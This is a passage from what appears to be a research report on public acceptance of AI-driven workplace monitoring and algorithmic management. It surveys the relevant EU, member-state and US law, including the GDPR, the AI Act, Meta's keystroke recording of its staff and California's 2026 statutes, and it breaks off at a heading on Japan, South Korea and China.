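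This partly explains why adoption is so low in Japan, where the firm has staff. Employers give cost as the main reason, and the OECD also mentions that Japanese business is less digitalised, but managers do report resistance. A population with little fear of AI in general can evidently still include workers who object to a particular system in their own office. Neither the low fear score nor the low adoption rate is a reliable guide to whether the firm's own staff would accept AI oversight.

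### Getting used to it

People may come to accept oversight because they live with it. AIM-WORK, a survey by the European Commission's research service, can be used to check this in the EU. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) describes the survey's telephone interviews with 70,316 people in all 27 member states in late 2024 and early 2025. Software recorded the working hours of 37% of workers and set the schedules of 24%. The survey counts monitoring separately from algorithmic management, which helps explain why its figures are lower than the OECD's.

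The Joint Research Centre's *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025) reports that algorithmic management was most frequent in Spain, Poland, Ireland and Romania. In Poland, software assigned tasks to 40% of workers, compared with 21% in the EU as a whole. Poles and Romanians were the most positive in the EU about automatic firing and among the most positive about monitoring. Familiarity with these systems may make workers more accepting of them, or employers may install them where they expect fewer complaints.

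Denmark doesn't fit the pattern of acceptance rising with exposure. Few Danes approve of monitoring and hardly any approve of automatic firing, yet another 2024 survey, cited by the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025), found that algorithmic management affected 70% of workers in Denmark, the highest share in the EU, and 27% in Greece, the lowest. The two surveys define algorithmic management differently, and this alone can change which countries look most exposed. The research service advises caution with all such figures.

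The Polish and Romanian results are more worrying when set beside evidence on job quality. *Job quality and the platformisation of regular work* (Mariscal De Gante Martin, Gonzalez Vazquez and Fernandez Macias, 2026) used AIM-WORK to compare the jobs of workers under digital monitoring and algorithmic management across the EU. It found worse job quality almost exclusively in central and eastern member states, while results in western countries were generally neutral. Approval is therefore high in some of the places where these systems seem to do workers the most harm. The study covers whole regions, so it cannot show that the Poles who approve are the ones with the worse jobs, but it is a reason not to treat approval as proof that a practice is harmless.

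The same problem arises with the different functions of algorithmic management. Europeans object less to software that directs workers than to software that evaluates them. But Mariscal De Gante Martin and Villani (2026), who also used AIM-WORK, found that systems that control how and how fast people work were most strongly linked to lost discretion and more intense work. Workers under all kinds of algorithmic management reported less autonomy, more stress and more difficulty taking breaks, and the effects tended to add up when several systems applied to the same person. The study compared workers at one time, so some of the difference may come from the kinds of jobs in which employers use such software.

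*Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) reports a laboratory experiment that shows how workers can come to tolerate treatment that costs them money. The researchers hired 382 players of the video game Minecraft to make an iron pickaxe in three ten-minute rounds. After each round, a manager rated the worker as a beginner, intermediate or advanced, which earned the worker nothing, 20 cents or 50 cents. The researchers randomly assigned each worker to one of four managers: a skilled human player, a human who saw an AI's recommendation, an AI that followed rules about progress through the task, or an AI trained on other people's ratings of gameplay videos.

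Human managers gave the top rating 46% of the time and paid an average of 29 cents a round. The rule-based AI gave it 1% of the time and paid 18 cents, about 40% less. Workers under the AI still considered their treatment just as fair, on average, and stayed about as motivated. Workers who were rated lower than they had rated themselves felt unfairly treated by a human manager, but much less so by the rule-based AI, perhaps because a low rating from a machine feels less like a personal slight.

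The other AI paid only 11 cents, and its workers did find their ratings less fair and lose motivation. It is unclear whether the deeper pay cut or the way this AI judged performance caused this. People from the same pool responded quite differently to the two AI managers, and answers to a survey question about "an AI manager" could not have predicted that difference.

The workers had an average age of 26, 70% were male, and they could not talk to one another. They worked a shift of about 40 minutes, which is very different from holding a job that pays the rent. The experiment compares managers, not countries, so it cannot show whether Germans would have protested sooner than Poles. It suggests that in any country, a lack of complaints is weak evidence of fair treatment.

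Long exposure to monitoring does not remove people's worries either. In an earlier OECD survey of finance and manufacturing workers in seven countries, most of those who said that AI at work involved collecting data on them had concerns about it. Among those in finance, 62% felt more pressure to perform because of the data collection, and 58% feared it would lead to biased decisions against them.

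### Job security, unions and law

People who expect AI to take their jobs might reasonably dislike the idea of it managing them. S&P Global (2026) asked internet users in several countries whether they feared AI could someday eliminate their job. In India, 68% said they did, as did 67% in South Korea, 47% in China and 45% in the United States. India was also among the most fearful countries in the 20-country study, which supports this explanation. But China and the United States had almost the same level of fear about job loss, while they were at opposite ends for fear of AI in the six occupations. The surveys used different samples at different times, so this comparison is rough. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for worries about job loss or privacy.

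Unions could lower acceptance by teaching their members to be suspicious of monitoring, or raise it by winning enough influence over monitoring to make it tolerable, as the Nordic union survey suggests.

In *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, Milanez (2025) tested consultation in a laboratory. Workers, managers and representatives from works councils (elected bodies that represent a firm's employees) discussed the design of a new technology. They agreed on a version that they thought would keep the productivity gains and improve the workers' jobs. Milanez calls for trials with more participants, sectors and countries. If the result holds up, some of what surveys record as national attitudes to monitoring may be attitudes to having it imposed.

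The neutral results for western Europe in AIM-WORK are consistent with this. Mariscal De Gante Martin and colleagues argue that labour market institutions (the laws, agreements and bodies that govern work) prevent much of the harm there. That would explain why the same software has different effects in different countries, but not why approval is lower in some of the countries with better results. Perhaps people with strong protections come to expect more and so judge the software more strictly.

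Existing law is the hardest explanation to test. People may come to think a practice is wrong because the law restricts it, or accept it because they trust the law to limit its use. Countries with different laws also have different unions, industries and histories, so comparing national averages cannot separate these influences. To isolate the effect of law, researchers would need to ask the same workers the same questions before and after a new law took effect, preferably along with a similar group in a country where the law had not changed.

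## What the law allows in the European Union and its member states

Germans and Poles hold very different views of software that monitors workers, but most of the law that governs such software is the same in both countries. The European Union makes this law through regulations, which apply directly in all 27 member states, and directives, which set out what each state's own law must achieve. A worker can seldom rely on a directive against a private employer until the state has passed that law. Member states can also add stricter rules.

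| EU law | What it means for an employer | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Legal basis, impact assessment, limits on solely automated decisions | Applies since 25 May 2018 |
| AI Act: prohibited practices | No inferring of workers' emotions | Applies since 2 February 2025 |
| AI Act: high-risk systems | Human oversight, record-keeping, telling workers | Postponed from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
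| Platform Work Directive | Human review and limits on data, for platform workers only | Deadline for national laws passed on 2 December 2026; four states met it |
| Quality Jobs Act | Possible rules on algorithmic management in all jobs | Not yet law; proposal expected in December 2026 |

### Data protection law

The GDPR covers almost any computer processing of information about an identifiable person, whether by a script that logs the length of calls or by an AI model that scores messages.

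An employer first needs a legal basis for processing workers' data. Consent rarely qualifies, because the regulation requires it to be freely given and a worker can't easily refuse her boss. The employment contract justifies only the processing needed to carry it out, such as recording hours in order to pay wages. That leaves the employer's "legitimate interests" as the basis for most monitoring. The interest must be genuine, the processing must be necessary to achieve it, and the workers' own interests must not outweigh it. Intrusive monitoring often fails the necessity requirement. For example, a manager who can find an overloaded support team by counting unanswered tickets does not need software that reads everyone's messages.

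The employer must also tell workers what data it collects and why, collect no more than it needs, and delete the data once it is no longer needed for that purpose. Data collected for one purpose can't automatically be used for another. Extra restrictions apply to information about health, religion or union membership, all of which appear in workplace chat.

The European Court of Human Rights added to these requirements in 2017. The court is separate from the EU, but its case law applies in every member state. Bogdan Bărbulescu, a Romanian engineer, had lost his job after his employer read private messages he had sent from a work account. Although the firm had banned private use, the court ruled in his favour, partly because the Romanian courts had not checked whether the firm had warned him how far the monitoring would go, or whether it could have used a less intrusive method.

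The employer must carry out a data protection impact assessment before starting any processing that is likely to put people at high risk. The written assessment describes the system, explains why it is necessary and proportionate, identifies the risks to workers and sets out measures against them. Where appropriate, the employer must ask workers or their representatives for their views. If the risk remains high despite the measures, the employer must consult the data protection regulator before going ahead. The German and Polish regulators have published lists of processing that needs an assessment, and both lists include forms of employee monitoring.

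Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. For decisions based on a contract or consent, the worker must still be able to obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

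Much depends on the word "solely", because most employers can have a person sign off on an automated decision. Two rulings from 2023 make that signature a weak defence. In one, about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the party that receives it relies heavily on it. Courts have not yet settled how far this reasoning applies to managers who use scores, rather than banks.

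The other ruling concerned the dismissal of several Uber drivers, whom the company had cut off from its app after its systems flagged them for fraud. A Dutch court accepted in 2021 that Uber's staff had reviewed the cases, and therefore held that the decisions were not solely automated. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed this in April 2023 because Uber had not shown that the review was much more than symbolic or that the reviewers were qualified. An employer therefore has to be able to prove that a person really considered the case.

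Regulators can impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In December 2023 the French regulator, the CNIL, fined Amazon's French warehouse company €32 million, mostly over data from the scanners that workers use to handle parcels. The CNIL objected to three indicators, which recorded items scanned less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one, breaks in scanning of ten minutes or more, and breaks of between one and ten minutes. It also considered keeping every worker's data for 31 days excessive. Amazon contested the fine before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, which can overrule the CNIL on such indicators.

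### The AI Act

The AI Act applies only to software that infers how to turn its input into predictions, recommendations, decisions or other content. It therefore covers a model that scores messages but not a simple time log, even if a model wrote the log's code.

The Act bans AI systems used "to infer emotions of a natural person in the areas of workplace" and education, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. It makes an exception for medical and safety reasons. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act, defines an emotion recognition system as one that relies on biometric data, meaning data from a person's physical or behavioural characteristics. The European Commission's guidelines limit the ban to such systems. An employer therefore may not use AI to detect anger in a call-centre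 worker's voice or to judge her mood from the rhythm of her typing, but the ban does not cover software that looks for anger in the words she types.

This boundary could change because the guidelines do not bind the courts and the article that contains the ban doesn't mention biometric data. Regulators also have not tested it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that, about a year after the bans took effect, no authority had announced any action to enforce them.

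The Act does not ban most other uses of AI to manage workers, but it classes many of them as high-risk. Ropes & Gray, another law firm, quotes the list, which covers AI used to decide on promotion, dismissal and the terms of work, to allocate tasks according to a person's behaviour or traits, and to monitor and evaluate performance and behaviour. A planner that gives the best shifts to the fastest workers would be on the list, but one that assigns shifts purely by availability could fall outside it. The Future of Life Institute's *Recital 57* gives the official reason, which is that these systems can appreciably affect people's careers, livelihoods and rights as workers.

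Some systems on the high-risk list can avoid that label if they do only a minor or preparatory task. Software that profiles people can't use this exemption, as Faegre Drinker pointed out in a summary of the Commission's draft guidelines. Profiling includes any automated evaluation of someone's performance, reliability or behaviour at work, so a system that grades individual workers doesn't qualify.

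The employer's duties are in the European Commission's *Article 26*, the official text of that part of the Act. An employer that uses a high-risk system must:

- follow the provider's instructions for use
- assign human oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it
- make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months
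- tell workers' representatives and the affected workers before using the system at the workplace
- suspend the system and notify the authorities if it appears to present a serious risk.

Workers do not have to agree. The Act requires the employer only to inform them, and leaves any right to object to other laws.

None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for employment systems to 2 December 2027. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the duties were due to start. It cites late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities as the reasons for the delay. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline by the European Parliament's research service (EPRS) that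 was updated that month.

The delay may exempt some systems even after it ends. If a private employer's high-risk system is already in use before 2 December 2027, the duties will apply only if its design changes significantly after that date. This gives employers a reason to install such software early and then avoid significant changes to it. The rule is less clear for software that runs on a general model which the model's developer replaces every few months. A new model could well count as a significant change, though a vendor might argue that the product around it is the same.

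Whether a general model counts as high-risk depends largely on what its provider intends it to be used for. A developer that sells a general chatbot may not intend it to grade employees. If a firm repurposes the chatbot to do so, Article 25 of the Act can treat the firm as the provider of a new high-risk system. The firm would then take on duties such as risk management and technical documentation, which are much heavier than those of an ordinary employer. A manager who pastes a month of messages into a chatbot to grade an employee is unlikely to know this.

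### The Platform Work Directive

The strictest EU rules on algorithmic management apply to people who find work through digital platforms, such as food couriers and ride-hailing drivers. Most of these rules protect self-employed workers as well as employees, and they cover automated systems whether or not those systems use AI.

The directive forbids platforms from processing data from any source about a worker's emotional or psychological state. This closes the gap the AI Act leaves for typed messages. Platforms also may not process private conversations, collect data while the person is not working or offering to work, or use data to predict union activity. A human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026) adds that workers gain the right to be informed about automated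 systems, to have a human review significant decisions, and to contest decisions that affect their working conditions.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law, and most missed the deadline. On 1 December, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) listed only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as having done so. On 3 December, *Only four EU countries met the deadline* (Stawiska, 2026) put the number at four. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, because the Hungarian news site 444 tagged its article *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) with Lithuania and the other three.

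Germany and Poland missed the deadline. A month before it, *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) reported that the Bundesrat, which represents Germany's federal states, had to ask the government even to present a draft bill. In Poland, an Interia opinion piece, *Minął unijny termin. Polsce grożą dotkliwe kary* (2026), warned that the government's inaction could lead to fines for the country while thousands of workers wait for protection. National courts should interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but couriers in Berlin and Warsaw do not yet have most of the new rights.

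### What member states add

The AI Act lets member states keep or introduce laws that protect workers better, and the GDPR lets them write more specific rules for employment. The biggest difference between countries is how much say workers' representatives have.

Germany gives workers' representatives the most say. Under the Works Constitution Act, a works council has a right of co-determination over the introduction and use of technical devices designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance, so the employer must reach agreement with the council before using one. If they can't agree, a conciliation board decides. If the employer goes ahead without either an agreement or a board decision, a court can order it to stop. German courts read "designed to monitor" broadly, to cover any software that can record behaviour or performance, whatever the employer intends. The council also has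 a say in the general principles by which a firm assesses its staff.

These rights exist only where employees have elected a works council, and most small firms have none. In January 2024, the Hamburg Labour Court rejected a works council's attempt to stop an employer from letting staff use ChatGPT. The court found that the employer was not monitoring staff, because they used private accounts in a web browser and the employer could not see what the tool recorded about them. In December 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that agreements between employers and works councils must meet the GDPR's general requirements, including necessity, so a works council cannot agree to waive them.

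Italy's law also requires an agreement with union representatives, but an employer that cannot reach one can seek permission from the labour inspectorate instead. Article 4 of the 1970 Workers' Statute allows equipment that makes remote monitoring possible only for organisational or production needs, safety, or the protection of company property. Tools that employees use to do their work are exempt. A chat program would probably qualify, but in 2015 the labour ministry said a tool loses the exemption if the employer modifies it to monitor workers, for example by adding tracking software. By this reasoning, a model that scores the chats would need an agreement or permission. Since October 2025, a separate Italian law has also required employers that use AI to tell their workers.

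Since 2021, Spanish employers have had to tell works councils about the parameters, rules and instructions behind any algorithm or AI system that affects decisions about working conditions, hiring or keeping a job. A law on delivery riders introduced this duty, but the duty applies in every industry. Councils are also entitled to give an opinion before an employer introduces a new system for controlling work, but they cannot veto the system.

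### A proposed law for all workers

The European Parliament wants EU rules on algorithmic management that would also protect workers outside platforms. It cannot propose laws itself, but in December 2025 it voted 451 to 45 to ask the Commission to propose one (Carolan, 2026, *Meta's Worker Surveillance Tests EU Rules on AI and Labor*). Among other things, Parliament wanted to restrict the use of automated systems in hiring and firing.

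The Commission may include such rules in its planned Quality Jobs Act. On 30 November 2026, Aloisi and De Stefano wrote in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* that Roxana Mînzatu, the responsible commissioner, hoped the Commission would adopt the act in early December, with a chapter on algorithmic management. The act would then be only a proposal, and Parliament and the member states' governments would still have to agree on a text. The Platform Work Directive took five years from proposal to the deadline for national implementation. At that pace, a directive proposed in December 2026 would reach workers at the end of 2031.

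Aloisi and De Stefano, who favour a strong act, argue that privacy law was never meant to replace labour law. An employer can handle all data correctly and still set targets that nobody can meet. They want independent human review, collective bargaining over how employers introduce and design these systems, and a ban on intrusive surveillance. They also want employers to remain responsible for software they buy.

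Other changes could weaken existing protection. In May 2026, Carolan described a further package under consideration that would loosen the EU's digital rules. The Commission said the package would clarify how firms may use data to train AI, but Li Andersson, who chairs the Parliament's employment committee, feared that it could "upend the foundations" of workers' digital rights.

### Reach beyond the EU

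The AI Act and the GDPR can apply to a firm that runs its software from outside the EU. The AI Act applies to developers that sell AI systems or general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based, and to employers outside the EU if the system's output is used inside it. It therefore covers an office in Ohio that scores staff in Munich and sends them warnings. The GDPR applies to firms outside the EU that monitor the behaviour of people within it.

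EU law can also protect workers outside Europe. The AI Act covers every employer established in the EU and does not require the workers to be there too. The GDPR likewise covers processing in the context of a European establishment's activities, regardless of where the people live. If a company in Hamburg decides how to score its staff in Osaka, those employees have GDPR rights against it. They probably don't if an independent Japanese subsidiary both decides on the scoring and carries it out.

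National labour law is more local, as it generally follows the place where a person normally works. A German works council keeps its rights over staff in Germany even when a foreign parent company chooses the software, but it has no say over the scoring of staff in Ohio. To tell which rules protect a worker, a developer may therefore need to know both where she works and which company makes the decisions about her.

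### Meta's recording of its American staff

In April 2026, Meta told its US employees that it would record their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes and take periodic screenshots of their work computers. The program, called the Model Capability Initiative, was meant to teach AI agents how people use software. Meta said it would not use the data for anything else, and told staff they couldn't opt out on company laptops.

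Meta left out its European staff because, according to Carolan, EU privacy law does not permit such monitoring. No EU law mentions keystroke logging by name, but it would be very hard to justify under the GDPR's necessity test. In 2017, Germany's Federal Labour Court refused to let a firm rely on keylogger data to dismiss a web developer, because the firm had no concrete suspicion of serious wrongdoing when it installed the program.

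The exclusion did not keep European employees' data out. The Next Web's *Meta's employee mouse-click tracking tool is collecting EU data* (2026) relays a Reuters report, based on internal documents, that the program captured any email or message that an American employee sent or received, so it would have recorded a message from someone in Dublin to a colleague in California. Meta had told staff and the Irish Data Protection Commission, its main EU privacy regulator, that the program ran only on American machines and did not monitor Europeans. Even if the program ran only on American machines, the claim that it did not monitor Europeans could be misleading.

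The Austrian privacy group NOYB argued that using an employee's chats to train a model is incompatible with the reason she wrote them. If so, Meta could break the law without intentionally monitoring any European. According to The Next Web, Meta treated messages from Europe as an unavoidable by-product of recording its American staff. The GDPR has no general exemption for by-products, and a firm that records every message its American staff receive can foresee that some will come from Europe.

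Pressure from Meta's own workers had more visible results. Toohey (2026) reported in *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* that more than 1,500 people had signed a petition, and that by early June Meta was letting staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or request an exemption. Later that month, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Meta investigates security concerns of internal mouse-tracking tech used to track employees* that Meta would pause the program for an unknown period. In September, Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) described the program as suspended, after the protests and an internal leak that had exposed the collected data across the company.

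Plaintiffs in a California lawsuit dispute Meta's assurance about how it used the data. They allege that the company used AI tools and activity-monitoring data to choose whom to lay off, and that these tools singled out employees who had sought leave, according to The Irish Times' *Meta employees who sought leave were tagged by AI for mass lay-offs* (2026).

The Irish regulator had not opened a formal investigation by 1 June 2026, and no European authority appears to have ruled on the case since. So it is still unsettled whether the GDPR allows a firm to collect Europeans' messages through their colleagues abroad.

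### The German and Polish staff

The firm that wants to score its employees' messages every week and warn the lowest-scoring tenth would face nearly the same EU law in Germany and Poland. The AI Act's ban on inferring emotions probably wouldn't stop the firm in either country if the model reads only text. The Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027.

The GDPR is the main obstacle. The firm has a legitimate interest in good work, but it would struggle to show that it needs to score everybody's messages, including those of people nobody has complained about. Without a definition of a good message, it is even harder to show that the scoring is necessary, and the fixed quota of warnings tips the balance of interests further against the firm. The impact assessment would also have to cover possible bias between languages.

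The warnings may count as automated decisions. If the manager signs them without reading the messages, his part looks a lot like the review that failed to convince the court in Amsterdam. The firm could reply that a warning is less serious than a dismissal. That reply is weaker in Germany, where an employer usually has to give a warning before dismissing someone for misconduct, so the warning brings the worker closer to losing her job.

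National law differs between the two groups mainly in who can stop the plan. In Germany, a works council could block the scoring until the firm reached an agreement with it or won its case before the conciliation board. The firm would also have to consult the council before each dismissal, and any dismissal without this consultation would be void.

Poland's Labour Code, by contrast, lets employers monitor work email, and use similar forms of monitoring, if this is necessary to make full use of working time and ensure the proper use of work equipment. The monitoring must not violate the secrecy of correspondence or other personal rights. The employer must set out the purpose, scope and method of the monitoring in the workplace rules, a collective agreement or a notice, and tell staff at least two weeks before it starts. A union may have some influence over the workplace rules, but no Polish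 body has a veto like that of a German works council.

The firm could comply more easily if it asked for less, such as a weekly summary of each team's workload without names. In Germany it might still need the works council's agreement, especially for teams so small that the figures reveal who did what. Scoring only the American and Japanese staff would not fully solve the problem either, because the model would still read what their German and Polish colleagues wrote to them, as Meta's program did.

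Poles view monitoring software much more favourably than Germans do, but this difference would give the firm little legal support. When regulators balance an employer's interests against those of its workers, they consider what the workers can reasonably expect, which depends on their relationship with that employer and what it has told them. A national poll is no substitute for informing workers, and it has no bearing on whether the scoring is necessary.

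## What the law allows in the United States, Asia and elsewhere

In most American states, an employer may log keystrokes or score messages without having to show that it needs to. Many such plans fail in the EU because employers there must show this need. Japan and China also leave employers fairly free to monitor their staff, but courts in both countries have ruled that a low ranking alone does not justify dismissal.

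### The missing federal rule

Congress has never passed a general law on privacy, AI or monitoring at work. The closest is the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986, which forbids intercepting calls and messages except when one party consents. It also lets a firm read messages stored on a system the firm provides. An employer that runs its own chat system and has new staff sign a monitoring policy therefore faces little legal risk under the Act.

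Most American employment is "at will". Outside Montana, an employer can usually dismiss a worker for any reason that no law forbids, or for no reason. The employer can generally let software make the decision, provided the reason is lawful.

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination, including practices that put an ethnic group at a disadvantage without a business need, even if nobody intended it. An employer could therefore be liable for using a model that marks the messages of native Spanish speakers more harshly. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give cases of unintended discrimination low priority, but workers can still sue their employer and may be able to sue the software vendor too. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let a rejected job applicant continue suing Workday, which sells personnel software, on the theory that it had acted as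 the employers' agent. No court seems to have extended that theory to the developer of a general model used in such a product.

Federal labour law also protects most private-sector workers who discuss pay or conditions with one another, whether or not they have a union. If a model gives low marks to messages that complain about overtime, an employer that warns a worker because of those marks could be breaking the law. In 2022 the chief lawyer of the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces this law, proposed presuming that some intrusive monitoring was itself unlawful. Her successor withdrew the proposal in February 2025.

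Federal rules in the United States mostly restrict an employer's reasons rather than its methods. Annette Bernhardt, who studies technology and work at the University of California, Berkeley, overstates this slightly when she says "there are literally no rules of the road" for electronic monitoring and algorithmic management (quoted in Merchant, 2026, *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*).

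### State and city rules

A few states and New York City have begun to fill the gap with new rules, but most of these had not taken effect by early December 2026.

| Rule | What it covers | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144 | Bias audits of hiring and promotion tools | Enforced since 5 July 2023 |
| Illinois HB 3773 | Discrimination through AI; notice to workers | In force since 1 January 2026 |
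| Colorado SB 24-205 | Duty to prevent discrimination by AI | Replaced before it took effect |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Notice, correction and human review | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| California privacy rules on automated decisions | Notice, access, and opt-out or appeal | Start 1 January 2027 |
| California AB 1883 | No inferring of workers' emotions with AI | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| California SB 7 | Earlier version of SB 947 | Vetoed in 2025 |
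| California SB 947 | No discipline or dismissal by software alone | Starts 1 July 2027 |

New York City's law is the oldest and among the narrowest. An employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion only if an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year and the employer tells candidates in advance. The law does not cover monitoring or dismissal. Enforcement has been weak. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one breach, while state auditors found at least 17 possible breaches at the same companies. Since 2022, a separate New York State law has required employers to give new staff written notice of any monitoring of their calls, email or internet use.

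Illinois's HB 3773, in effect from 1 January 2026 according to the compliance website AI Law Tracker, forbids employers to use AI with a discriminatory effect in decisions such as hiring, discipline and dismissal. It also requires them to tell workers that they use AI for these purposes, but gives workers no right to refuse the use of AI or to have a person decide instead. A 2008 Illinois law requires companies to get written consent before collecting someone's voiceprint, so it could apply to some software that analyses calls.

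### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado passed the first broad American law on AI decisions in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. The original would have required employers to take steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination from 30 June 2026. A federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*), and the state's attorney general confirmed that he would not enforce it that summer (Lowenstein Sandler, *Colorado's AI Landscape*). The governor signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May (Workforce Bulletin, *Inside Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189*). AI Law Tracker continued to list the old act, but with the new one's start date. A developer that built its country rules from such a list could get employers' duties wrong.

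The Colorado General Assembly's official summary of the state's new AI law, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, defines the technology broadly to include anything that processes personal data and computes a score, ranking or recommendation used to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about a person. The main limit is that the output must materially influence a consequential decision, such as one about access to a job or pay. According to Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, the output must therefore be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome. Small firms and non-profits have to comply too. Venable's *Colorado's New AI Law* (2026) adds that the law regulates both the developers of these systems and the employers that use them.

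An employer must disclose that it uses such software, which it can do with a prominent public notice. If the decision goes against the worker, the employer must explain in plain language what part the software played. The worker can then correct inaccurate personal data, but not opinions, predictions or scores. For example, she could use this right to fix a wrong attendance record, but not a courtesy score of three out of ten. The law also provides for meaningful human review, which may matter more to her.

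Enforcement in Colorado will probably be lenient in the first months. The state's Department of Law issued revised draft rules on 6 October 2026 and wrote in an accompanying letter that the attorney general would focus on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) replied for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that this promise is not binding. He asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the date the first duties take effect.

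### California's laws of September 2026

On 30 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on AI at work. Unions had pushed for nine AI bills that year and won seven (Johnson, 2026, *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*). The most important of these for algorithmic management is SB 947. Newsom had vetoed a previous version in 2025 (California Federation of Labor Unions, 2026), and the veto stood (California Legislature, 2025, *Senate Bill No. 7*).

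GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces the law's text. From 1 July 2027, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If it relies "primarily" on one, the following steps apply:

1. A person must corroborate the output, either with the data behind it or with other evidence such as personnel files, peer reviews or the employee's work.
2. If the person can't corroborate it, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.
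3. The employer must tell the employee in a separate written notice that it relied primarily on the system and that a person checked the result.
4. On request, the employer must describe the employee's own data that the system used.

The definition of an automated system covers machine-learning software that gives a score or recommendation to help a person decide. A general chatbot would therefore qualify when a manager pastes in messages and asks who is doing badly, if the answer materially affects someone. Luna's recommendation to dismiss the shop worker in San Francisco would probably qualify too. Andon Labs could easily have corroborated that recommendation with the attendance record, but from July 2027 the company would also have to send the notice if it had relied primarily on Luna.

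The law does not define "primarily", so employers can argue that a score was only one factor among many. But once someone shows that an employer used such a system, the employer must prove that it followed the rules or did not rely primarily on the system. The civil penalty is only $500 per violation, so ten unlawful warnings might cost $5,000, plus any damages and legal fees. A union can waive the law in a collective agreement if the agreement protects workers from algorithmic management in other ways.

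The second law, described in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), forbids employers from using AI surveillance tools to recognise or predict a worker's emotional state, or to collect data from the nervous system. It names no start date, so it takes effect on 1 January 2027 under the general rule described in *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*. The EU's ban applies only to systems that use biometric data, whereas California's definition of a surveillance tool includes anything that collects communications. Software that detects anger in typed messages could therefore be lawful under the EU's AI Act but illegal in California.

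It is less clear whether the ban covers software that scores how a worker sounds to other people. Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls at the health company Kaiser Permanente, told Johnson that because her voice is hoarse, she had struggled with technology that scores her empathy. A vendor could argue that the software scores how she speaks without inferring her feelings. The Labor Commissioner or a court will have to decide whether to accept that distinction.

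Other monitoring stays legal. An earlier version of AB 1883, analysed by a committee of the California State Assembly, would also have banned inferences from a worker's gait and about protected activities such as organising, but the final text dropped both bans. Another new law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1331* (2026), covers only surveillance in workplace bathrooms. Neither law would have stopped Meta from recording its Californian employees' keystrokes.

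California's privacy regulator has added its own rules for businesses above certain size or data thresholds, such as annual revenue of roughly $28 million. The rules cover software that makes a significant decision without human involvement. Zweifel-Keegan explains that a person counts as involved only if they understand the output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A manager who signs whatever the software produces doesn't qualify, much as Uber's reviewers failed to convince the court in Amsterdam. Without that involvement, the business must give advance notice and offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a person, with exceptions for some employment decisions.

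### Federal attempts to override the states

Opponents of these state laws have tried several times to get the federal government to override them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. His executive order cannot repeal those laws, but it can make them expensive for states to defend.

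Members of Congress returned to the idea of overriding state AI laws in 2026. In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would do so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) specifies that the draft would override state laws on AI *development*, so a law like SB 947, which governs how employers use AI, might have survived. In September, Senate negotiators were working on another draft that would override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

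None of this had become law by early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet*, in the newsletter Transformer, reported that the three main proposals in Congress, including a revised bill from Trahan, would leave stronger state laws in place. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects state laws to keep differing after November's midterm elections, although a federal standard could follow. For now, employers have to follow the laws of their workers' states.

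### Japan, South Korea and China

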